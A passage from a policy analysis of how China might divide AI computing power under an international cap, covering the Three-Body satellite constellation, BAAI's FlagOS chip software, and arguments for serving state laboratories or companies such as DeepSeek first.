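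The project is meant to relieve a bottleneck between satellites and the ground. Most satellites send their raw observations to ground stations for analysis. The stations can receive only a limited amount, so users can make effective use of less than 10% of the data, and processing can take hours or days. Li Chao, the system's chief engineer, expects the problem to grow. In eHangzhou's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development*, he estimates that more than 3,000 remote-sensing satellites will be in orbit by 2032. At about 0.1 petabytes each per day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), they would produce about 300 petabytes a day, enough to occupy roughly 100,000 servers.

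A Three-Body satellite analyses data on board and sends down the result. It could send a forest fire alert within minutes or even seconds, while the usual method takes hours. Laser and microwave links let satellites share data, and engineers can update the AI models from the ground.

The laboratory has tested this on real tasks. In November 2025, a model with eight billion parameters surveyed 189 square kilometres of north-west China and identified stadiums and bridges under heavy snow, according to eHangzhou's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough*. Two of the satellites carry X-ray detectors and a model that classifies gamma-ray bursts (brief, very powerful explosions in distant space). The laboratory reports 99% accuracy for that model. By July 2026, the constellation had 20 AI models on board, double the number after the first nine months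 of tests.

All 12 satellites together can perform 5 quadrillion operations per second, or 5 PFLOPS. Some accounts use POPS instead, meaning peta operations per second, a unit that leaves open whether the operations use decimals or whole numbers. According to eHangzhou, this makes it the world's largest computing constellation by capacity in orbit. On the ground it would be a very small machine. If an Ascend 910C chip supplies about 0.78 PFLOPS, as the estimate for Cloud Brain III suggests, the whole constellation equals six or seven chips:

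5 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 6.4

The part of Cloud Brain III in trial operation is 2,000 times as fast as the 12 satellites combined. In a 90-day training run at 30% of rated speed, the satellites would perform about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, compared with 2.3 × 10^25 for that part of Cloud Brain III.

In practice the satellites could not train a large model together. Such training needs very fast links between chips, and nine months after launch the laboratory had connected only six of the satellites. The laboratory would also have to send the training data up from Earth over limited radio links. Running a trained model is much easier. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it can fit on a single onboard computer.

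The finished constellation is supposed to have 1,000 POPS, according to Wang in China Daily's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025). That is 200 times its present capacity, but about 0.06% of China's AI computing stock at the end of 2025. At best, it would match the rated speed of Cloud Brain II, a machine from 2020.

eHangzhou gives a target a hundred times higher, 100 quintillion operations per second, for a network of more than 1,000 satellites. This is probably a translation error. Chinese writes one quintillion (10^18) as 百亿亿, literally "a hundred" followed by "a hundred million" twice, and a translator could easily carry the "hundred" over into English. The hardware points the same way. Each satellite now supplies about 0.4 POPS. A network of 1,000 satellites would need 1 POPS from each to reach the lower target, and 100 POPS from each to reach the higher one.

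The project is also behind schedule. In May 2025 the laboratory said it would have more than 50 satellites by the end of that year, but the capacity eHangzhou reported in July 2026 still came from the first 12. The laboratory has kept its goal of about 100 satellites by 2027 and aims for around 1,000 by 2032.

The constellation hardly matters for dividing a capped allowance, because even at 1,000 POPS it would take up about 0.13% of the example ceiling of 795,000 PFLOPS. Inspecting it would be harder than allocating its share, since inspectors cannot visit a satellite to count its chips.

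The constellation also has weaker official status than Cloud Brain III. The accounts describe it as a project that Zhejiang Lab started with partners around the world, and none places it on the central government's list of major science facilities. Like Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhejiang Lab does not appear to be on the Entity List. It was not among the January 2025 additions, which included Peng Cheng, or in the March rule that listed BAAI.

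### Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

BAAI became known for its large language models, especially the WuDao series of 2021. Its director, Wang Zhongyuan, said in January 2026 that the competition was no longer about the number of parameters. As Zhang reported in *China's BAAI Sees AI Shifting From Language Models to Physical World Understanding* (2026), the academy now emphasizes world models, which learn to predict how a physical scene will change. Robots and self-driving cars could use these predictions to plan their movements.

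At its June 2026 conference the academy also released four AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. One, developed with Beijing's Anzhen Hospital, helps doctors read heart MRI scans. Wang said it diagnosed heart disease as accurately as the hospital's leading specialists, according to Zheng's *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (2026) in the China Securities Journal. Another is meant to help scientists at every stage of their work, from reading the literature to writing the paper. Specialised tools like these usually need far less compute than a frontier model, although research on world models could require a lot of compute if the academy pursued it at scale.

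LabIndex's *BAAI*, an entry in an online directory of AI laboratories, lists Meituan and Megvii among the academy's founding members, which adds two companies to the backers already named, Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Under a cap, ByteDance would compete with the academy for compute, as Alibaba would with Zhejiang Lab. According to the same entry, Wang was a vice-president at the video company Kuaishou before he joined BAAI, so the present directors of both Zhejiang Lab and BAAI came from the technology industry.

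We found no first-hand source for BAAI's budget or total compute. The academy runs a computing platform called Jiuding, according to LabIndex, but its capacity is unclear. BAAI may also get compute from Beijing's public AI computing platform, which passed 10,000 PFLOPS in March 2025, though the Beijing Municipal Government does not list the academy among the platform's users.

Two larger computing figures reported for Beijing are the city's and should not count towards BAAI's share. In January 2026 Yang Xiuling, the head of Beijing's development and reform commission, announced a plan for a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026). Xinhua does not name BAAI as the cluster's builder, owner or user. If the chips matched the Ascend 910C, the cluster would have about 78,000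 PFLOPS, almost five times the planned speed of Cloud Brain III. CGTN (2026) reported that the city also aims to have 200,000 PFLOPS in total by 2027 to support its AI industry.

The academy's place in Beijing's 2024 AI plan is also indirect, since the plan gives each task to a city department or district and never mentions BAAI. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024) set a target of three to five advanced foundation models (general models that others can adapt) by the end of 2025. It also called for 100 excellent industry-specific models. The city would build a platform to connect computing centres so that companies could train large models and other organisations could use them.

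The academy fits the plan mainly through its encouragement of open-source models under Chinese control, which need software that works on Chinese chips. The development and reform commission, one of the bodies that wrote the plan, later supported BAAI in producing that software. BAAI is also one of the research institutions in the "Beijing Solution", a separate scheme started by the city's science commission to use Chinese chips, complete computers and models in fields such as AI for Science and healthcare. Ecns.cn's *The 2025 Artificial Intelligence Computing Conference Held in Beijing* (2025) describes both efforts. In both, BAAI helps other organisations use compute, and neither gives BAAI a known amount of compute of its own.

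People and ideas have also moved from BAAI into companies. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor who led BAAI's WuDao project, co-founded Zhipu, which develops the GLM models. Zhipu grew out of a Tsinghua research group, so BAAI was only one of its origins. Still, the connection shows how compute used in a state-backed laboratory can later help a company through what researchers learned there. The laboratory's contribution is hard to measure, however, because the successful models are released under the company's name.

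### FlagOS and the many kinds of Chinese chip

BAAI's most important contribution to Chinese computing is probably FlagOS, open-source software that lets developers write an AI model once and run it on chips from different makers. Each Chinese chip maker has its own designs and software, so moving a model from one maker's chips to another's can take weeks, much like the move from Nvidia to Ascend. Lin Yonghua, BAAI's chief engineer, said China had many AI chips but needed a shared layer between them and the models, according to CCTV+'s *AI open-source system FlagOS 2.0 released at ZGC Forum* (2026).

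FlagOS has four core libraries, and each handles part of the work:

- FlagScale divides a model's training or use among many chips.
- FlagGems supplies the basic operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers.
- FlagTree translates those operations into instructions for a particular chip.
- FlagCX moves results between chips, including chips from different makers.

A developer can then leave most of the model's code unchanged, and the software handles the differences between chips. BAAI launched version 1.5 in September 2025, and 23 institutions jointly developed version 2.0, which came out on 27 March 2026.

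By that spring FlagOS supported 25 chips from 16 makers, according to Huanqiu's *智源研究院携众智 FlagOS 亮相中关村论坛* (2026). The developers had completed full training runs on chips from six Chinese companies and on five clusters of about a thousand chips each, some of which mixed different kinds of chip. They trained a 32-billion-parameter multimodal model on one cluster of Hygon chips.

Huanqiu reported that the trained models were close in quality to those trained on leading international hardware, but it did not say what share of their rated speed the chips reached. The clusters were about a tenth of the size that CAICT considers necessary to train a large foundation model from scratch. Training on ten thousand chips of several kinds would be much harder, because the faster chips would often have to wait for the slower ones.

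The evidence is stronger for running finished models. After DeepSeek released its V4 models, the FlagOS team got the smaller one, V4-Flash, working on at least eight kinds of chip. These included Huawei's Ascend and chips from Nvidia and Alibaba's chip company T-Head, according to Huanqiu's *智源 FlagOS 完成 DeepSeek V4 多芯片适配 ,AI 算力适配获新突破*. The team rewrote all the basic operations the model needs so that none depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

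Memory was another obstacle. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, although it uses only 13 billion of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek stores them in a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, which many Chinese chips cannot process directly. FlagOS therefore offers a version in BF16, a 16-bit format, where each parameter takes two bytes:

284 billion × 2 bytes = 568 gigabytes

A common type of Chinese chip has 64 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone need at least nine chips. The usual method of splitting a model works best within one server, which typically holds eight. The FlagOS team developed another method that avoids this limit and also allows the use of chips with only 32 gigabytes. The BF16 version still needs more memory than DeepSeek's original, so wider compatibility requires more hardware.

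FlagOS developers have since also adapted Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model to four Chinese chips, from Moore Threads, T-Head, MetaX and Hygon.

FlagOS could be especially useful under a cap on total holdings. Suppose a company's code runs only on Ascend chips and the only idle cluster nearby uses Hygon chips. The cluster counts against China's allowance even though the company can't use it. FlagOS would let the company run its code there, so China would get more work from the same number of PFLOPS. The gain would depend on how many clusters are idle because of incompatible software. Some may be idle because they are badly run or have too few customers, which FlagOS would not fix.

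BAAI's engineers need access to many kinds of chip for their work on FlagOS, and occasionally to a thousand or more chips at once. Other owners could lend them these chips, so the work does not require BAAI to own a very large cluster. Huanqiu does not identify the owners of the five training clusters.

Government money also supports companies' use of FlagOS. A 2026 list from the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission, *2026年度"中央引导地方"及"新一代信息通信技术创新"专项众智FlagOS加速计划方向拟立项课题公示清单*, names proposed projects that build on the software. The proposed recipients include the model developer ModelBest, China Telecom's AI company and several robotics firms. Part of the programme is called 中央引导地方 ("central guidance for localities"), through which the central government funds local science. This is BAAI's clearest tie to a national funding programme.

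### BAAI on the Entity List

The United States added BAAI to the Entity List on 25 March 2025. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security accuses BAAI and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring, and trying to acquire, American items to support China's military modernisation. It also says they developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes.

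The accusation is more specific than the one against Peng Cheng, which covered seven organisations and several unrelated activities, but it is unclear which part applies to BAAI. The academy is known for models and software, so the charge about chips may fit the other company better. The bureau published no evidence that BAAI had built a particular model for the military. Chen reports in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation* that BAAI called its listing a "mistake" and demanded that Washington reverse it.

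As with Peng Cheng, officials review licence applications for exports to BAAI with a presumption of denial. BAAI's listing also carries the label "footnote 4", which extends the licence requirement to certain goods made outside the United States with American technology or software. For example, anyone supplying the academy with a chip made in Taiwan may need an American licence.

These restrictions give BAAI a practical reason to develop software for Chinese chips, as do the American chip controls on Chinese companies. The academy has continued to work with foreign organisations since its listing. At the March 2026 forum where FlagOS 2.0 came out, it signed a cooperation agreement with the Eclipse Foundation, a European non-profit that manages open-source software.

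## The case for serving state laboratories first

None of the four laboratories has machines large enough to justify priority. Even Cloud Brain III, once finished, would take up only about 2% of a national cap set at half the 2025 stock. The case for serving state laboratories first depends on what the government could get from them that it could not get from companies. Supporters of that case have written about China's existing chip shortage, not an international cap, so this section infers how their views would apply to a cap.

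### Zhang Yunquan's national team

Zhang Yunquan made the best-known version of the argument in March 2024. He is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology and a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* reports his complaint that a "battle of a hundred models" had spread China's computing resources too thinly and delayed the country's "sovereign-level foundation models". He wanted the state to coordinate resources and form teams as it had for "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programmes that produced China's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite by 1970.

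The complaint had some basis, since Chinese companies and laboratories had released 79 large models by May 2023, and many more followed. State media promoted this variety as a strength, while some technology experts called it redundant and wasteful, as Colville explains in *Hundred Model War*.

Zhang said in Global Times' *Political advisor proposes establishing national team to address China's supercomputing bottleneck* (2024) that his proposed team would bring together leading experts and the major AI chip makers to develop chips, software and whole systems that could compete with Nvidia's for training large models. The team would also set national standards and choose the best technical route for Chinese chips. Zhang did not name any of the four laboratories, and his team included companies. He argued for pooling resources under state direction, which does not by itself show that state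 laboratories should get compute first.

Zhu Songchun had made the same comparison a year earlier, when he proposed that China treat artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-like abilities, as today's "Two Bombs, One Satellite". He also called for nationally planned clusters of research, industry and funding (ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*). Zhu directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which is separate from BAAI. Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed the institute's founding in 2020, according to Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025). Zhu comes closer than Zhang to arguing that state laboratories should come first, but he runs a laboratory that would benefit.

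Later statements are milder. In August 2025 Xiong Jijun, a vice-minister of industry, promised to guide the "orderly development" of computing infrastructure, according to China Daily's *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (2025). Lian Yuming, another CPPCC member, called for a better national computing network in China Daily's *Call to optimize computing power network* (2026). Li, a research assistant at Fudan University, comes nearer to Zhang's view in *Building Foundational Public Infrastructure for AI Compute, Research, and Data* (2025), which recommends learning from the American national laboratories' shared public facilities for advanced computing, trusted data and safety assessment. But none of the three asks the state to serve its laboratories first, and the state could support strong public laboratories while still letting companies have compute.

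### Where the bomb and satellite analogy fits

The bomb programme had a fixed goal, to explode a nuclear device, and other countries had already done it. Frontier AI has no such end point, and developers disagree about how to make progress. BAAI, for example, has shifted its emphasis from language models to world models. If China put most of its allowance behind one national team and the team chose badly, the country would have little compute left for the alternatives.

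The State Council's "AI Plus" plan (2025) called for "multi-path technology exploration", which is hard to reconcile with a single team for frontier models. Under a cap, giving compute to a state team could also hold back DeepSeek or Moonshot. China did not face this risk when it gathered its best scientists in state teams in the 1960s, because it had no private technology companies then.

The analogy works better for chips, which were the main subject of Zhang's proposal. Nvidia has shown what a good training chip can do, so a Chinese team would have a known target. But the government still wants competition in such work. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, it promises to improve "race-track" selection for key technologies, according to Euclera's English translation. Under that method, several teams work on the same problem and the state backs those that do best.

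### The argument under a cap

Adapted to a cap, the argument has four steps:

1. Under a fixed ceiling, a training run that largely repeats another one uses compute that China cannot replace by buying more chips.
2. The government can direct its own laboratories more easily than it can direct companies.
3. State laboratories work on things that the country needs and companies underfund, such as domestic chips, AI for Science and safety testing.
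4. The government should therefore meet the laboratories' needs before it divides the rest among companies.

Duplicated training ties up computing power that a cap would make scarcer. Ten developers might each spend 90 days training a similar model on 10,000 PFLOPS, the part of Cloud Brain III reportedly in trial operation. Together they would occupy 100,000 PFLOPS, or 6.3% of the end-2025 stock. Under a cap at half that stock, the same runs would take 12.6% of the permitted total. If one run would have been enough, the other nine would waste 90,000 PFLOPS for 90 days.

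That is a serious problem, but training uses only part of China's compute. On 19 July 2026 Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions after requests for its Kimi K3 model approached the limit of its cluster, according to Zhu Guowei and Jiang Baozheng's *仅靠模型突破成就不了AI大产业* (2026). Fewer duplicated training runs would free some chips for serving users, but only if the government let companies have them. Supply was tight even while the stock of compute was growing. CCTV News's *全球竞逐AI 中国的解法是什么？* (2026) puts the stock at 1.88 million PFLOPS at the end of March 2026, 18% above the December figure if the two counts used the same method.

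Publishing a trained model also saves other developers from repeating the training run. Wang Jian, Zhejiang Lab's director, said in March 2026 that a developer who releases a model's weights (its trained parameters) is in effect sharing the computing power and electricity spent on it, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). A state laboratory can build on a DeepSeek model, and a company can build on a laboratory's. Any developer that publishes its models provides this saving, so it gives state laboratories no special claim to computing power unless companies stop releasing theirs.

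The claim that companies underfund important work is strongest for domestic chips. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), from Zhongguancun Laboratory and two other Chinese research bodies, list supply-chain risks and incomplete, highly dependent software among the main obstacles to Chinese computing. A company that trains on unfamiliar chips suffers the delays itself, while its competitors benefit from the improved software. But the government could also pay companies to train on domestic chips. Liu Qingfeng, chairman of iFlytek, proposed special financial support for companies that make domestic AI chips or train large models on them (Ma, *LLMs using domestic chips need of hour*, 2025). iFlytek trains models, so he too had an interest in the outcome.

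AI for Science can bring large gains that companies may not be able to sell. Changping Laboratory, a national life-science laboratory, made its protein-folding simulations between a thousand and a million times faster, according to The Star's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in two months* (2026). But Zhu Xiangdong, a materials researcher at Sichuan University, told Xinhua in October 2026 that data was the first barrier to using AI in laboratories, because materials data had long been scattered and poorly standardised. A science laboratory without good data could hold reserved chips it was not ready to use.

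Safety testing needs so little compute that it adds little to the case for going first.

### How the whole-of-nation system would carry it out

The government can act on such a priority through the whole-of-nation system, in which the leadership selects a technology and officials bring together state bodies, universities and companies to work on it. MERICS notes that Peng Cheng Laboratory describes itself as carrying out this policy. Its part is to supply large-scale computing. With Huawei, it also leads the China Computing Net, which is meant to distribute computing power across the country like electricity.

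A 2026 call for proposals shows in more detail how the state assigns work. *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, issued by the office in charge of China's national AI research programme (新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室), sets out six two-year tasks. One is to build AI agents for particular sciences that can propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. The agents must use common interfaces so that a larger research system can schedule them automatically, and the teams must combine their results as the responsible body requires.

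Under a cap, the office could attach a compute allowance to each task. A laboratory that won a task would receive its chips or machine time before companies divided what was left. This would give the government more control than a general allowance, because it would know what the compute was for. But companies can win tasks too, and they would then receive the allowance. The government promises in its new five-year plan to help them take on more national research projects.

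State laboratories may also be harder to direct than the argument assumes. Local governments founded or support all four, and new-type R&D institutions can choose their own research topics. In 2024 the head of the National Data Administration had to urge local governments to avoid "blind and disorderly" construction of computing centres. The government also has some influence over companies. Since 2017 it has chosen leading AI companies for a "national team" and given them particular fields to develop.

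Johnson describes a division of labour in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into large-scale products. According to the official account of an April 2025 Politburo meeting on AI, companies should lead a joint innovation system with universities and research institutes. The whole-of-nation system could therefore carry out a laboratories-first rule, but China's leaders have not used it to give laboratories general priority over companies.

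### What the national plans promise

The 15th Five-Year Plan offers the laboratories some support. In it, the government promises to make full use of the "leading role" of national laboratories and to help them head major research tasks. The plan says much less about new-type R&D institutions, which the government will encourage and regulate. Of the four laboratories, this wording favours Peng Cheng, if MERICS is right that it also takes part in the national laboratory system.

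In the next chapter of the plan, however, the government says it will concentrate innovation resources in companies, and gives projects, platforms, data and talent as examples. Compute is not on that list, as a supporter of the laboratories could note, but the chapter on compute does not reserve any for laboratories either. There, the government favours market-oriented construction and operation of computing centres, encourages buyers to rent capacity, and promises lower costs for small companies.

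The plan's promises for research mostly cover what researchers should build: scientific models, research platforms and good datasets. The government will also study whether to build very large AI clusters, but does not say who would use them. In the similar AI Plus plan, the State Council calls for AI upgrades to major science infrastructure, a category that includes Cloud Brain III, and for affordable compute that is "accessible to all". Neither plan puts state laboratories ahead of companies.

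The plans could still help the government enforce such an order later. They call for more national monitoring and scheduling of computing power, and Peng Cheng already hosts a test platform for this. A government that can see where chips are and how they are used could move either a laboratory's job or a company's to the front of the queue.

### Inspection as an argument for public facilities

Supporters could also argue that moving more compute into a few public facilities would make a cap easier to verify, because inspectors would have fewer sites to visit. This argument is an inference from how a cap on total holdings would work, and neither Zhang nor Zhu proposed it. China would have to declare where its chips were, and inspectors would need to check the declaration. Peng Cheng's main machine would be fairly easy to declare because it has a known site, a published target speed and a place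 on a national facility list, whereas a company may spread its work over many data centres and rent some of them from other owners.

The benefit would be small if the laboratories held only a few per cent of the national allowance, since inspectors would still have to check the rest. Large company clusters are also hard to hide. Li Bin, a senior vice-president at the computer maker Sugon, told Xinhua that computing systems were becoming larger and more concentrated. That trend should make commercial compute easier to find.

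Other countries might also trust a state laboratory less than a company. If the Chinese government wanted to break the agreement, it would probably find it easier to order its own laboratory to hide a training run than to order a company with outside investors and foreign customers to do so. Giving inspectors access to Peng Cheng would be even more sensitive because the laboratory has a cyber range. Public ownership would make it easier for inspectors to count chips, but it would not reassure them about how the chips were being used.

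### Other state bodies in the queue

A rule that put state research first would not necessarily put these four laboratories first. In April 2026 Sugon announced a cluster of 60,000 AI chips in Zhengzhou, the largest in China dedicated to AI for Science, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). It has roughly three times as many chips as the finished Cloud Brain III is estimated to have, but the chips differ, so it may not be three times as fast. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, where Zhang works, has used the cluster to cut the time for screening materials from years to days. Zhang's own institute could therefore compete with the four laboratories for reserved compute.

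The Zhengzhou cluster belongs to a national supercomputing network built under the science ministry's guidance. In December 2025 the network gained an AI agent that can plan research, allocate computing power and run simulations, and more than a thousand institutions could use it (The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system*, 2026). Sugon's 100,000-chip cluster joined the network in July 2026. Wang and Ma report that by October researchers had adapted more than 300 applications for it, over 20 of which ran on the full system. Provinces also have claims on computing power. Sichuan launched its own science platform that month, with Chinese-made computing hardware and a model that uses about 35 billion parameters for each piece of text.

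The four laboratories have a weaker claim to computing power for AI for Science, because the supercomputing network already serves many scientists. They have a better case for work that a general computing service does not do, such as BAAI's software for different chips or Peng Cheng's tests of new hardware designs.

The number of claimants also affects how much computing power is left for companies. By April 2026 the supercomputing network offered more than 200,000 GPUs, the type of chip most widely used for AI. If each were as fast as an Ascend 910C, which probably overstates their speed, they would supply about 156,000 PFLOPS. Protecting all of that would take almost 20% of the example ceiling, compared with 2% for Cloud Brain III. Some of the network's users are companies, so the government would also have to decide whether "state first" meant state-supported machines or state-employed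 researchers.

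## The case for serving commercial laboratories first

The case for serving companies first starts with their record of building China's best-known AI models. Users leave them and rivals overtake them, so they learn quickly what works. They also employ engineers who can keep a training run going on thousands of chips. Their sales and the spread of their models abroad serve the government's plans for growth, so Beijing would have good reason to protect them if compute ran short. The analysts and founders who make this case were discussing China's present chip shortage, so applying their views to an international cap is an inference.

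### Who builds China's models

*Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American think tank RAND, attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to innovation at private technology firms. It credits state support with making the industry more competitive, partly through research, talent and subsidised compute. *China's AI industrial policy*, Chan's newsletter summary of the study, gives state-backed laboratories a role in basic research, standards and talent. Setting standards and training researchers usually take much less compute than training a frontier model. If this division of labour is right, companies should get most of the compute available under a cap. But the study also criticises the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies, so it does not support giving them chips without checking how they use them.

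China's model registry supports the same conclusion. Developers must file a generative AI model with regulators before they offer it to the public. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 filings made up to November 2025 and found that private companies had led in developing and deploying models since 2023. State-owned firms, universities and public laboratories had become more active but remained secondary. China Telecom, for example, had five models and China Mobile had three. Qian concludes that the industry is a free-for-all with no central plan.

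The registry is a better guide to who serves the public than to who does the most advanced research. It has one entry for each family of models, so all of DeepSeek's versions together count the same as a legal model from a regional government office in Guangxi. It contains no figures for compute and leaves out research that never reaches the public, which would include much of a state laboratory's work.

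Qian also found that most leading developers were working on specialised commercial products, such as virtual presenters for online shopping broadcasts. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which concentrate on large general-purpose text models, were in the minority. A rule that put all companies first could therefore send a lot of compute to work that does not advance frontier AI.

### Getting more from each chip

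Better ways of using chips would be especially valuable under a cap on total holdings. Chan (2026) testified to a US House committee that Chinese companies had turned to better algorithms and engineering because they had fewer chips and less capital than their American rivals.

One method is the mixture of experts, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek's V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters at a time:

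13 ÷ 284 ≈ 4.6%

The model needs roughly 1/22 as much arithmetic as one that used all 284 billion parameters. The real saving is smaller, because a model that used every parameter would probably be more capable.

Companies have also reduced the computation needed to process long texts. A standard model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. DeepSeek developed a method that makes fewer comparisons. Moonshot combined standard comparisons with a method whose computation grows only in proportion to length, and its design can handle up to a million tokens. The company also built its Kimi-K2-Thinking model to run with 4-bit whole numbers, which take a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones. Alibaba has promoted 4-bit formats for its Qwen models too, although Chan notes that very low precision can make a model worse.

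Some of the companies' progress came from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan accepts that Chinese companies did this on a large scale but argues that it cannot fully explain their results, because distillation improves a model only up to a point and American researchers recognise the published Chinese work as original.

This is good evidence that companies can do a lot with limited compute, but weaker evidence that they should be served first. State laboratories could copy the methods that companies publish, as Zhipu did with DeepSeek's way of handling long texts. Chan also thinks that scarcity drove much of this work. If so, companies with a generous allowance might try less hard to save compute. Still, companies need chips to test new methods, and a laboratories-first rule that left them very few would slow that work.

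Commercial laboratories' methods are easier to copy than their engineering teams. On a cluster of ten thousand chips, hardware fails regularly, and a team has to notice the fault, replace the machine and restart the training run without losing much work. The government could reassign chips faster than it could assemble such a team. It could try to move the engineers as well, but some might join another company instead.

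### What DeepSeek's founder said about chips

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in 2026 that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", according to meeting minutes cited in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He meant computing power, and did not think China was short of talent or technology. If he is right, an extra cluster would be more useful to a company like DeepSeek than to an organisation that still had to build its team.

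In July a purported transcript of the four-hour meeting spread on the Chinese internet, and Momentum Works published parts of it in *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026). Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) treats it as evidence that compute is what keeps China's top developers from catching up. Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026) notes that Bloomberg had not verified the posts. But it also reports that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because the coverage had frustrated Liang, which suggests that at least some of it was accurate.

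Liang also had a reason to stress the shortage, since he was asking for money and DeepSeek wanted to expand its computing capacity. His diagnosis is still plausible, because Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions that same month when its cluster was nearly full, and companies rarely give up sales just to persuade investors that computing power is short.

### Jobs, taxes and city governments

Companies would also have political support in a dispute over compute. Alibaba and ByteDance employ many people and pay a lot of tax, so a compute cut that shrank their business would affect city budgets. DeepSeek is much smaller, and its influence comes mostly from prestige. Kam (2026) argues in *China's AI Start-ups as "National Champions"* that China increasingly presents its AI start-ups as companies that can make manufacturing more productive and reduce dependence on foreign technology.

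City governments want such companies badly enough to subsidise new models. Many cite the number of models developed locally as a sign of innovation, Qian found. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for more than 80% of the filings, and each except Jiangsu also has one of the four state-backed laboratories. Hangzhou, for instance, has Zhejiang Lab, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The city's leaders could lobby hard for a larger local share of a capped allowance, but it is less clear which of the three they would favour.

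The national government has its own reasons to protect companies. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers mainly want to spread AI through factories, hospitals, schools and government services, and that artificial general intelligence is not their goal. Companies already have the customers and products for this, but laboratories would usually need a company to bring their work to market.

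Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, so foreign developers can run them on their own machines. This strengthens the argument in one respect, because China gains influence abroad from that use without using any of its computing allowance. But Chan points out that American companies, which mostly sell access to closed models, make far more revenue from theirs.

### The state as part-owner of DeepSeek

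Government funds also own shares in AI companies. Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money in industries the state wants to develop, have built up 7.7 trillion yuan in commitments over two decades, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. DeepSeek long took no outside money, but it raised two large rounds in 2026.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
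|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 50 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Share from state investors | About 2% | About 27% |
| Main state investors | National AI fund | National AI fund, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life, two securities firms |

The state's role in the June round was smaller than many had expected. In May, *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) said that DeepSeek's first outside funding had come from the Chinese government. Some also speculated that China's main state chip fund would lead the round. Instead, Liang was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

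The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund put 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek on better terms than the other outside investors got. They had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, give up voting rights and keep their shares for five years. The national fund bought its shares directly, can vote and can sell at any time, according to Chen (2026), in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*. These terms come from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify them (Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*). Company records confirm that the fund is a direct shareholder. Its stake after the round was about 0.28% (Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股*, 2026), far too little to outvote Liang.

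The October round brought in much more state money. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* revealed its details, and Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) gives the state share as 27%. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts the company's value after the round at about 615.5 billion yuan. The stake that state investors bought in October was therefore roughly:

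0.27 × 105.5 ÷ 615.5 ≈ 4.6%

Including the shares from June, state investors would own about 5% of DeepSeek. The October investors also used a partnership, so most of the state investors may have no vote, but it is unclear whether the October investors accepted the same terms.

A 5% stake in DeepSeek gives some powerful state bodies a reason to care whether it gets chips, though it does not make DeepSeek a state company. China Mobile and China Telecom are especially important because they also run data centres. Under a cap, they could benefit both from renting capacity to DeepSeek and from the value of their shares. China Telecom also has a joint research unit with Peng Cheng Laboratory, so it would have interests in both DeepSeek and a state-backed laboratory.

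State money could also weaken the argument that only state-backed laboratories follow government direction. Cheng (2025) found that local governments rely more on financial support than on coercion to bring AI companies into line with central goals. Beijing could use compute in the same way, offering a company a larger allowance if it trained on Chinese chips or published its models.

### Serving users takes compute from research

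A company that receives compute for frontier research may use much of it to serve customers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token and serving takes about two, so serving three tokens takes about as much compute as training on one. After training ends, serving continues for as long as people use the model.

For a model the size of V4-Flash, each token served takes about 26 billion operations. Suppose users send and receive one trillion tokens a day, and the chips achieve 30% of their rated speed:

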